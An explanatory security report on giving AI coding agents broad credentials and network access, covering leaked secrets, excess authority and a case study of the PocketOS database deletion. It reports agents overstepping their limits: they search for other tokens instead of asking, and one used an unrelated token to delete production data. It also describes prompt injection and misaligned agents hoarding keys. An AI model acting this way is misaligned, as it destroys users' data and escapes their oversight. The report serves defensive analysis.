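# Security Risks of Giving AI Agents Broad Credentials and Internet Access

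## What agents, credentials and network access are

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a command shell, a web browser or an online service. Developers use agents to write and test code, publish software packages and manage servers. Nearly all of this work involves signing in to a service, so the agent needs credentials: passwords, keys, tokens or anything else that proves identity or permission. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that the agent usually inherits the credentials already in the developer's environment, typically an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and a token for publishing packages. Many developers also give the agent an open internet connection and rely mainly on a container for protection, which only partly isolates the agent from the machine it runs on.

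Much of the security risk comes from excess authority, which is any access an agent's credentials give it beyond what its task requires. For example, an agent that only has to fix a failing test may hold a key that can delete a database.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. GitHub hosts software projects, a repository holds one project's files and their history, and an issue is a bug report or request posted there. A program called the harness sits between the developer and the model. It runs the model, passes it text and carries out its tool calls. Cursor, Codex and Claude Code are harnesses. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

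Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives the outline of the loop. With the GitHub details filled in, it runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the developer's message and a description of each available tool.
2. The model outputs a structured request: the name of a tool (here, one that lists issues) and its arguments (the repository's name).
3. The harness may test the request against its own rules or show it to the developer for approval. Then it runs the tool.
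4. The tool attaches the developer's GitHub token and sends the request over the internet. In some setups a credential broker, a trusted program outside the agent, adds the token at this point, so that the agent never holds it.
5. GitHub checks the token and returns the issues.
6. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

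Anthropic runs web search and page fetching on its own servers, so network restrictions on the developer's machine do not limit where those requests go.

Permission checks happen at two points in this sequence. The harness can check at step 3, and for a long time it did so by asking the developer to accept or refuse. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on most Claude Code plans would start in a mode where a classifier makes most of those decisions instead of the developer.

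GitHub checks the token at step 5. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that a service should validate a token of this kind and serve the request if the token is valid. The service should refuse the request if the token has expired or its permissions do not cover the operation. The request does not include the reason it was made, so if one token covers both operations, GitHub cannot distinguish the summary the developer wanted from an unwanted bulk copy of private code. Ganesan points out that services also cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the human whose credential it uses.

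### Kinds of credential

A password is a secret string that a person enters to prove who they are. An API key does a similar job for software. A service issues a long random string for an account, and any program that sends the string can use the service on that account. A personal access token replaces a password on the command line or in a program. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that such a token carries its owner's access, subject to any limits the owner set.

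An SSH key is a pair of files that developers use to log in to servers and upload code. The private file produces a signature, and the server checks it with the public one. An OAuth token is a string that a service issues to an application once the account's owner approves the application, which never needs the owner's password. A session cookie is a string that a website stores in the browser after sign-in, and a copy of it can be enough to take over the session.

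Most of these are bearer tokens or behave like them. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. An SSH key does not meet that definition, because the server requires such proof. Ganesan still counts it as a bearer secret, and for practical purposes he is right, because someone who copies an unprotected private key file can produce the same proof from another machine.

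A credential's scope is the operations it permits and the resources it covers. Its blast radius is everything that one mistaken use or theft of it could damage. A credential is ambient when any program running as the user can read or use it, even if the program's task doesn't require it. Coding agents can reach many ambient credentials because they work through the user's terminal. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, starting the program in a folder gives it access to the files there and to "any command you could run".

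### Networks, containers and virtual machines

Egress is network traffic leaving the place where the agent runs. Open egress means the agent can connect to any address on the internet. The usual restriction is an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact.

A container is a set of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that hosts it. Developers commonly mount a host folder into a container, which makes the folder available inside, and changes made on either side appear on the other. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. A sandbox is any restricted environment for running code, including both of these. It limits what the agent can do to the host machine, but not what a GitHub token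 permits at GitHub.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The principles that apply here come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for computers that several people share. One of them, least privilege, is the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when nobody is attacking. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

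Organisations rarely achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. These figures describe the kind of access control that AI agents now rely on, not the agents themselves.

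Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. GitHub checks the token on each request, but the token identifies only an account. Because a bearer token works for anyone who holds it, the request may have come from the account's owner, an agent, or a script in a package that the agent installed.

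A confused deputy is a program that has authority from two sources and uses the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the idea through a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into runnable form, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a directory named SYSX, so staff had given it permission to write to any file there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to it, and the compiler overwrote the records.

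Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all names in other directories, since users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy attributed the fault to mixed authority. The compiler wrote statistics under its own licence and debugging output on behalf of the user, but it could not specify which authority to use for which file. His solution was the capability, a single item that both designates a file and authorises its holder to write there. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

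An agent has a similar problem. It works with the developer's credentials, and it reads text from the developer, from strangers' web pages and from other people's code, all in one stream. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) apply Hardy's analysis to this case in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. (They work for a company that sells a credential vault, though this argument doesn't depend on the product.) The parallel is limited because Hardy's compiler wrote only where its code or a user directed it, whereas an agent can pick a damaging target that nobody named.

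### An example laptop

The later discussion uses an invented case. Ruth, a developer at a small company, runs a coding agent in a container on her laptop, with her project folder mounted into it. When she starts the container, she passes in her GitHub token and a cloud key that she normally uses to deploy the company's software. The company's cloud account has a staging database, which holds test data, and a production database, which holds customers' live records. The agent's task is to fix a test that fails against the staging database.

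| On the laptop | What it permits | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted project folder | Reading and changing every file, including a settings file with the staging password | The code and the staging password |
| GitHub token | Reading and writing every repository that Ruth can reach | Reading and writing one repository |
| Cloud key | Creating, changing and deleting anything in the company's cloud account | Nothing |
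| Staging database | Full control, with the password from the settings file | Reading and writing test data |
| Production database | No password on the laptop, but the cloud key can delete the database or reset its password | Nothing |
| Internet access | Connections to any address | The model's provider, GitHub, the staging database and a package registry |

Ruth never decided to give the agent the production database. It came with the cloud key.

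### Why people work this way

Narrow access takes effort to set up. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, which reach only the repositories and operations that the owner selects. Its instructions for creating one have fourteen steps, some of them optional. The owner chooses an expiry date, an account or organisation, the repositories and the individual permissions, and may have to look up which permission each operation requires. If an organisation requires approval for these tokens, a new one can read only public material until an administrator has reviewed it. GitHub also lists several things that fine-grained tokens cannot do, including contributing to a public project where the user is not a member and working across more than one organisation at once. The older "classic" token avoids these obstacles, but it covers all the owner's personal repositories and all those in every organisation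 that the owner can access.

Creating one carefully scoped token probably takes minutes, since GitHub supports links that fill in most of the form in advance, but people tire of doing it repeatedly. Parkinson and colleagues work through the example of an agent that reaches GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A classic token with full repository scope gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access. Summarising the issues of one repository needs two read-only tools. The user's next task, though, is to fix a failing build, which requires write access that a token limited to the first task lacks, and the task after that may involve a different repository.

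Agents also stall when they lack access. Without the staging password, Ruth's agent cannot run the test, and without a connection to a package registry, it cannot install a missing library. It has to wait for her, so she cannot leave it working while she does something else. Parkinson and colleagues write that a broad grant lets tasks finish but leaves unneeded authority in place, while a narrow grant with frequent approvals shifts the work to users, who are likely to approve broad increases just to make progress. Broad access is also the default, so a developer who changes nothing gets an agent with the developer's own permissions.

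### Three routes to harm

Harm can come about on this laptop in three ways, and they call for different defences.

The first is the agent's own overreach or mistake. An agent overreaches when it uses access or takes an action that its user did not authorise, without an attacker prompting it. Ruth's agent might find that the staging password has expired and use the cloud key to reset it, though she never offered the key for that. Or it might mistake the production database for the staging one and clear its tables. Anthropic separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes like the second, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect. It also lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, but reported that it did not see this in practice. The distinction matters for training a model, but a credential permits the same deletion in all of these cases.

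An outsider can also steer the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The outsider needs no credential because the agent already has Ruth's.

The remaining route is a leaked secret, where someone obtains a copy of a credential and uses it from another machine without involving an agent. Kenney and colleagues trace how this can begin when someone pastes a key into a chat. Conversation history, logs and generated code may then all contain the key, and if it is a long-lived bearer token, it keeps working for anyone who finds a copy.

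One incident can involve more than one route. For example, a planted instruction could cause an agent to send a key to a stranger, who uses it later. Closing one route can leave the others open. If Ruth moved the cloud key into a broker, nobody could copy it from the container. But Kenney and colleagues note that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised and destructive operation. The agent could delete the production database as easily as before unless the broker refused the request.

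## How credentials reach an agent, what they permit and where copies remain

Ruth's staging password starts as one line in a settings file. Developers usually call this file `.env` and keep it in the project folder, where their software reads it at start-up. Ideally it would contain only test credentials, but eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) explains why live ones end up there too. A small online service may have no test mode, and building a local imitation takes a lot of time and may still miss unusual cases, so using the real key is easier.

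### From a file into the agent's processes

Many programs receive their secrets as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. By default, a program passes its variables on to every program it starts. If Ruth put her GitHub token and cloud key into the container this way, the harness has both, and so does every shell command it runs. If the agent installs a library, the library's installation script gets the cloud key too.

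GitLab, which hosts code much as GitHub does, describes the same exposure for its own agents in *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*. The agents can read every environment variable in the developer's shell session except three, whose names suggest they hold tokens for GitLab's own services. Their shell commands can open any file, including files outside the project and files that match `.gitignore`. Developers list `.env` in `.gitignore` so that Git, the program that records a project's history, will leave it out. This keeps the password out of uploads but doesn't stop a program on the laptop from reading the file.

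Agents often reach online services through MCP, a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. It defines how a harness gets a list of the tools a program offers and how it calls them. The program offering the tools is called an MCP server, but it often runs on the developer's own machine. In the issue-listing example, this server adds the token to the request. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, lists this handling of authentication among an MCP server's core functions.

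*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reports that most MCP servers take their token from an environment variable or from the command that starts them, and that the value often comes from the harness's configuration file. Trail of Bits saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database. The model doesn't need to see the token, since only the server uses it. But an agent with a shell can usually open the configuration file, which is on the same disk.

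### From tool output to the provider's servers

A secret enters the model's context, the text that the model receives, as soon as a tool prints it, even if nobody asked for it. Ruth's agent might run the failing test and get back an error message that contains the staging database's full address, including the password. It might also search the project for a setting's name and get the matching line of `.env`. *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* describes a similar case, in which the developer jankovd found stored secrets in a list of matching lines. jankovd had written rules to keep Claude Code from reading the folder that held them, but the rules applied only to the harness's file-reading tool.

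With each request, the harness sends the context, including the conversation so far, to the provider (the company that runs the model). If the third of twenty tool calls prints a password, the harness sends that password with the next eighteen requests unless it trims the older results first. The provider's terms determine how long it keeps a copy, which was 30 days in jankovd's case.

Reading a single file can send many credentials to an outside AI service, as a case from the security company NordLayer shows. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review some proposed changes to a program. The project's written instructions directed the assistant to a file containing a GitLab access token. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence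 service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. Once, it was working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then reported that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

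NordLayer sells network security, and its own monitoring product observed the sessions, so the case also serves as advertising. TechRadar doesn't name the affected company and reports no misuse of the passwords. Still, the mechanism is ordinary. Someone had directed the assistant to a file from which it needed one line, and the simplest way to get that line was to print the whole file. The company could have avoided most of this exposure by keeping the GitLab token in a separate file, although the environment variables would have remained readable.

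### Calculating excess authority

The NordLayer assistant needed one credential and found several. The number of credentials is a poor guide to the possible damage, because what a key permits can range from a single harmless query to everything. Parkinson and colleagues instead count permissions, which they define as pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "delete" and "the production database". An agent's effective authority at any moment is the set of permissions it can exercise, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach.

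Excess authority is then a subtraction of sets. If the agent can reach credentials 1 to *n*, each permitting a set of pairs *P*, and the task needs the set *N*, then:

excess authority = (*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ) − *N*

The ∪ sign means union, so a pair belongs to the total if at least one credential permits it, and it counts once even if several do. Removing a credential therefore takes away only the pairs that no other credential covers. If Ruth's container held an SSH key as well as the GitHub token, and both could write to the same repository, the agent could still write there after the token was revoked.

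Suppose an agent is given the classic GitHub token, with its roughly 40 tools, to summarise one repository's issues, and that the user can reach 30 repositories (an invented figure).

| | All tools | Tools that can write |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the token opens | 40 | 16 |
| Repositories in reach | 30 | 30 |
| Tool–repository pairs | 1,200 | 480 |
| Pairs the task needs | 2 | 0 |
| Excess authority | 1,198 | 480 |

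The total is approximate because it treats every tool as acting on one repository, and a few, such as a search across all of GitHub, don't. It also depends heavily on how finely one divides the operations. Parkinson and colleagues group them into broad classes and suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. On that scale, reading and writing in 30 repositories comes to 120, while reading in one comes to 1. That ratio of 120 to 1 compares with 600 to 1 by the other method, for the same token and task. Neither ratio estimates a loss. The weights also deliberately leave out confidentiality, so reading a private customer list counts the same as reading a public help page.

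The subtraction is harder in practice for two reasons. First, one credential can lead to another. Ruth's cloud key can reset the production database's password, so the total should also include the pairs that the new password would permit. Second, nobody knows *N* exactly when a task begins. If the test fails because of a bug in another repository, the agent needs access that seemed excessive ten minutes earlier. The formula is more useful for comparing two setups than for scoring one.

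### How common long-lived keys are

A copied credential is more useful to a thief if it works for longer. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) tried to find out what kinds of credential MCP servers use. His employer, Astrix Security, sells products that manage agents' credentials. He found 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and downloaded each one's README, the file that introduces a project to its users. He then used a language model to extract what credentials each server needed and how it received them.

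By this method, 88% of servers need credentials. About 53% rely on static API keys and access tokens, which stay valid for a long time and which people rarely replace. Only 8.5% use OAuth, which can supply short-lived tokens with limited scope if the developer implements it properly. Of the API keys, 79% reach the server as plain environment variables.

About 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real MCP servers, and Skverer estimates that his collection covers about 19% of the 20,000 servers on GitHub, or 3,800. He also doubts the 88% figure, because a language model reading a README can easily misjudge whether a server needs a credential. In 26.4% of cases, the model detected a credential but couldn't classify it. Even if all of those servers used OAuth, static credentials would still be more common, at 53% to 35%, so the finding that static keys predominated in late 2025 seems fairly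 reliable.

These figures concern how long credentials last. They don't measure excess authority, because a static key can have a narrow scope. Skverer wanted to separate tools that change data from tools that only read it, but the READMEs didn't contain enough information for the language model to tell them apart.

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, scans each year's public GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) for leaked ones. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in 2025, meaning secrets written directly into a file. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports earlier totals of about 21 million in 2024 and 11 million in 2021.

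People leaked more secrets in 2025 mainly because they published far more code, although the number of leaked keys for AI services grew by 81%. The total number of leaked secrets grew by 34%, while public commits grew by 43%, to about 1.94 billion. The number of secrets per thousand commits therefore fell by around 6%, to roughly 15.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, whose instructions often put the key in the configuration file or the start-up command. Commits made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This doesn't establish that the tool causes leaks, because commits made with an agent may be larger or may come from newer projects with more keys to set up. GitGuardian itself stresses that a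 person still decides what to accept and publish.

Radware's *The New .env*, also from a security vendor, supports that reading for one kind of file, the project instruction file that coding agents load at the start of each session. Radware searched these files for keys. In more than eight out of ten cases, a person had typed the key in, usually to get the tool running, and then forgotten about it. The harness loads the key along with the rest of the file, so it enters the context every session without a tool having to print it.

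Leaked secrets also stay valid for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Its study of 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud malware gives some idea of how copies accumulate. The malware spread through software packages and collected credentials from the machines it reached. GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets across these machines, or about nine copies of each. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers, so the average is only weak evidence about a laptop like Ruth's.

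### Agent skills that print secrets

Installing an agent skill adds another program that can read these credentials. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts that the agent can run. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. They took a snapshot of all 170,226 skills there on 12 February 2026 and drew a stratified random sample of 10% (17,022). They couldn't test the full set because each suspicious skill had to run in its own monitored sandbox.

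First, software ran static tests on the skills. It dropped the 8,343 whose descriptions and code contained no words or patterns associated with credentials. In the remaining descriptions, it looked for credential terms close to verbs such as "send", "store" or "log", and for phrases typical of prompt injection or of attempts to trick someone into revealing a key. In the code, it checked whether a credential went into a function that writes to a log, saves a file or uses the network. These tests left 3,156 candidates.

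For the dynamic tests, the researchers ran the candidate skills with fake credentials, talked to the agent over several turns, and recorded network traffic and system activity under normal and hostile conditions. The tests flagged 1,427 skills. Three reviewers then compared each skill's stated purpose with what it had done, and confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

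The careless skills contained 1,371 separate flaws, and debug logging accounted for 1,007 of them, or 73.5%. Programmers routinely print values to see what a program is doing. In an ordinary program, the value appears only on the programmer's screen. A harness passes everything a script prints to the model, so printing a key puts it into the conversation, where a later question can retrieve it.

The 73.5% is a share of flaws, and one skill can contain many. Chen and colleagues also define a leak broadly, as any exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the skill's function neither declares nor requires. A key that reaches the model's context therefore counts as a leak even if no outsider sees it. They report that 89.6% of the affected skills were exploitable in tests they ran in their own sandboxes with fake keys. The result shows that the leaks happen when the skill runs, mostly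 in routine use, but it doesn't show how often anyone has stolen a key this way.

The developers of 107 skills had mistakenly published their own credentials in the code. After the researchers reported these cases, developers fixed 91.6% of them. But over 50 forks, which are other people's copies of a repository, still contained secrets that developers had removed from the originals.

### Secrets in saved approvals

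Claude Code can store a secret even if no skill or script prints it. When it asks for approval to run a shell command, a developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The harness then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), some rules cover any command that begins a certain way, while others cover one exact command. An exact command is saved in full, including any password in it.

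GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows an example of a saved rule that permits a request for a project's closed issues and contains a dummy access token in plain text. It's easy to save a real credential this way by mistake. The security professional behind ironPeak describes approving commands after a half-second glance and later finding database passwords and API keys in a settings file that was in the repository's history.

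When Claude Code first writes the file in a Git repository, it tries to keep the file private by adding the file's name to the developer's personal list of files for Git to ignore. That list exists only on the developer's computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that someone has already committed.

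Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub repositories for the file and published its findings in November 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. Secrets appeared in 1,122 of the copies, which together held 1,379 different secrets. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* lists some of them, including 379 database passwords, 122 high-privilege keys for the database service Supabase, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

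Apiiro also searched saved chat transcripts, older versions of the file, and a separate settings file that teams deliberately commit to share. This raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and in the notes that agents write for handovers and deployments.

Apiiro didn't test whether any of the credentials still worked. It counted a value as a secret if it either matched a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server, and if an AI reviewer agreed. Some of the 2,539 may therefore be expired, and a few may not be secrets. One organisation Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro didn't say whether anyone had misused the secrets.

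About 1.1% of the copies on GitHub contained a secret. The security firm Lakera had found a higher rate in April 2026 on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428. Of those files, 33 contained live credentials, or about one in 13. The two firms searched different places and may have counted secrets differently, so the rates are hard to compare.

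Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that Claude Code had historically not removed secrets from what it saves and that his team was looking into ways to prevent this. The ideas included basic secret scanning and using auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands, to catch commands that contain secrets. He recommended auto mode over saved rules, but when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode, he answered "Yeah good catch".

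Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the files it creates. Apiiro's data only partly fit that explanation. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file. This suggests that the agent took part in the commit in about half the repositories, and that the ignore list hadn't prevented it. It doesn't prove that the agent chose to include the file, since the developer may have told it to commit everything in the folder.

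His other recommendation was to use the secret scanning that GitHub and similar hosts provide. Apiiro tried two widely used scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907, or 81%, and missed 215. Scanners mostly look for the recognisable formats that services give their keys, so they can miss a database password that somebody typed into a command, because it can be any word.

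Deleting the file doesn't undo the exposure. Git keeps earlier versions, and Apiiro found 734 more secrets that existed only in them. It also found 211 forks that carried the same secrets as the originals. In half of the repositories with an exposed secret, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever held, so that the old ones stop working, before cleaning up the repository.

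### Secrets in stored agent sessions

Developers can search their own repositories for copies of credentials, but they can't search a company's servers. Cursor disclosed an example of the risk in November 2026. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises Cursor's account. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, and Fireworks exposed it. The key gave read-only access to a single storage area that the two companies used for sharing data.

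That area held traces of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A trace is a record of what passed between the user, the model and the tools, so it can include anything that a user pasted or a tool printed. Some of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into online services that Cursor's staff worked with, and found more credentials there, including some that customers had sent to Cursor's support team. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received the extension, which tried to set up lasting remote access to their machines.

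The key that started this could read one storage area and change nothing, so by the usual measures it had very little authority. On Parkinson and colleagues' scale, it would get the lowest weight, 1. But the stored text contained other credentials, so the key also gave access to everything those credentials permitted. Similarly, if a read-only agent can read old transcripts, logs or support tickets, its excess authority includes whatever any working key in them would allow.

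Cursor says that credentials in the traces affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers, or fewer than 100 in every million. According to Cursor, the incident didn't affect customers' code repositories, its production systems or people who used Privacy Mode, an optional setting. It says the traces came only from sessions without that setting. Cursor deactivated the Fireworks key, replaced other credentials and notified the affected users. Customers whose own keys were in the traces or support messages couldn't delete those copies themselves, so they had to replace the keys.

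## How agents use access that nobody meant them to use

Most of the credentials within an agent's reach go unused. The agent tends to pick one up when something stops its work. Suppose the staging password in Ruth's settings file has expired, so her agent can't run the test it has to fix. In the reported cases, the next events often come in this order:

1. The task hits an obstacle. The staging database refuses the password.
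2. The agent looks for another route. It searches the files and environment variables it can read, without telling Ruth about the problem.
3. It finds a credential. The cloud key is one of the environment variables.
4. It assumes a limited effect. It goes ahead as if a change made for a staging task could only touch staging.
5. It acts before anyone looks. The cloud service accepts the key and carries out the request, and Ruth finds out afterwards.

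No attacker is involved, and the agent is still working on Ruth's test throughout. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. Anthropic wants its harness to block the search itself, before the agent uses any token it finds, because whoever created those tokens may have meant them for another task.

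Working around obstacles is also much of what developers want from an agent. It should install a missing library or find a file that has moved. An expired password looks like the same sort of problem, but getting around it means using authority that Ruth gave for something else.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions by agents, including overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The table shows how each applies to Ruth's laptop.

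| Cause | What goes wrong | On Ruth's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve | It uses the cloud key to reset the staging password |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what an action will affect | It clears the production tables, taking them for test data |
| Prompt injection | The agent follows an instruction that an outsider planted | A comment in downloaded code leads it to send the cloud key to a stranger |
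| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | It keeps a copy of the key for a purpose that no task gave it |

Overeagerness and honest mistakes are easy to confuse. An overeager agent can have all the facts right and still lack permission. An agent that makes an honest mistake may have permission for what it is trying to do, but it does something else. Asking Ruth "may I use this key?" would prevent the overeager act, and checking which database the address belongs to would prevent the mistake. Real cases often combine the two. Anthropic logged one deletion of shared code branches as overeagerness, although it followed from a misinterpreted instruction and could equally count as a mistake.

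The evidence on misalignment comes mainly from the companies that make the models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report published with the model, Anthropic says it saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals during training, and no clear case of a deceptive or very surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task. The model was still changing during training, so these observations don't describe the finished product exactly. Anthropic also ran an automated audit of about 100,000 queries built on roughly 750 scenarios, and it accepts that a test of this size will miss some very rare failures. Overeagerness and mistakes are therefore likelier explanations when an agent does damage and nobody attacked it, but the tests can't exclude misalignment.

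### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single request, Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the production data was gone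 in nine seconds.

Railway kept each volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion erased them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

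Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane announced this on 27 April after hearing from Railway's chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer asks for them. The agent's request used an older route that made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable and deleted volumes immediately. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since added the same delay to the older route.

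The permanent loss was much smaller than Crane's first post suggested, although his customers had problems over the weekend. Neither account explains how deleting a volume would have fixed a credential mismatch. Abdelwahab says only that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have avoided this by choosing a different token. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", with full control. He adds that users had been asking Railway for limited tokens for years.

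Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. Crane's was an account token, the broadest kind, which gives access to everything its owner can access. A workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token covers a single project and can be limited to one environment within it. Railway also supports OAuth, with finer permissions, for outside applications.

Railway's reply therefore directly contradicts Crane about environments and resources. Crane may well be right about operations, since none of the three tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited to particular operations. The missing limit matters because the token was meant for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the production system, which Crane doesn't say, he would have needed a token that worked in production. A project token might then have protected his other projects but still allowed the deletion of this volume.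 A token limited to domain operations would have prevented the deletion.

Both sides fault the way Railway let users create tokens, which is probably the point that matters most to other developers. Crane says that nothing warned him of the token's reach when he created it. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Both have interests in the matter, since Crane had lost data and contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's tools for agents. But Abdelwahab's concession counts against his own company, which makes it more credible than the rest.

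### The agent's written confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as proof, with the agent "on the record, in writing".

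The agent's admission of guilt is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes each reply from the text in its context, which by then held the request, the news that production data was gone, a set of safety rules and a question from an angry customer. An admission of guilt is a likely continuation of such text, whatever the cause. The model keeps no separate memory of the processing that led to the request, so its explanation could draw on little except the transcript, which Crane could read himself.

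Parts of the confession can be checked against the transcript, which would show whether Crane had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened the documentation. The transcript can't show whether the agent "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging, unless the agent wrote this beforehand. Crane's post reproduces the request and the confession but no earlier reasoning. That guess is also the only evidence that this was partly an honest mistake. Without it, the better-established facts suggest overeagerness, because the agent used a token made for another purpose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete.

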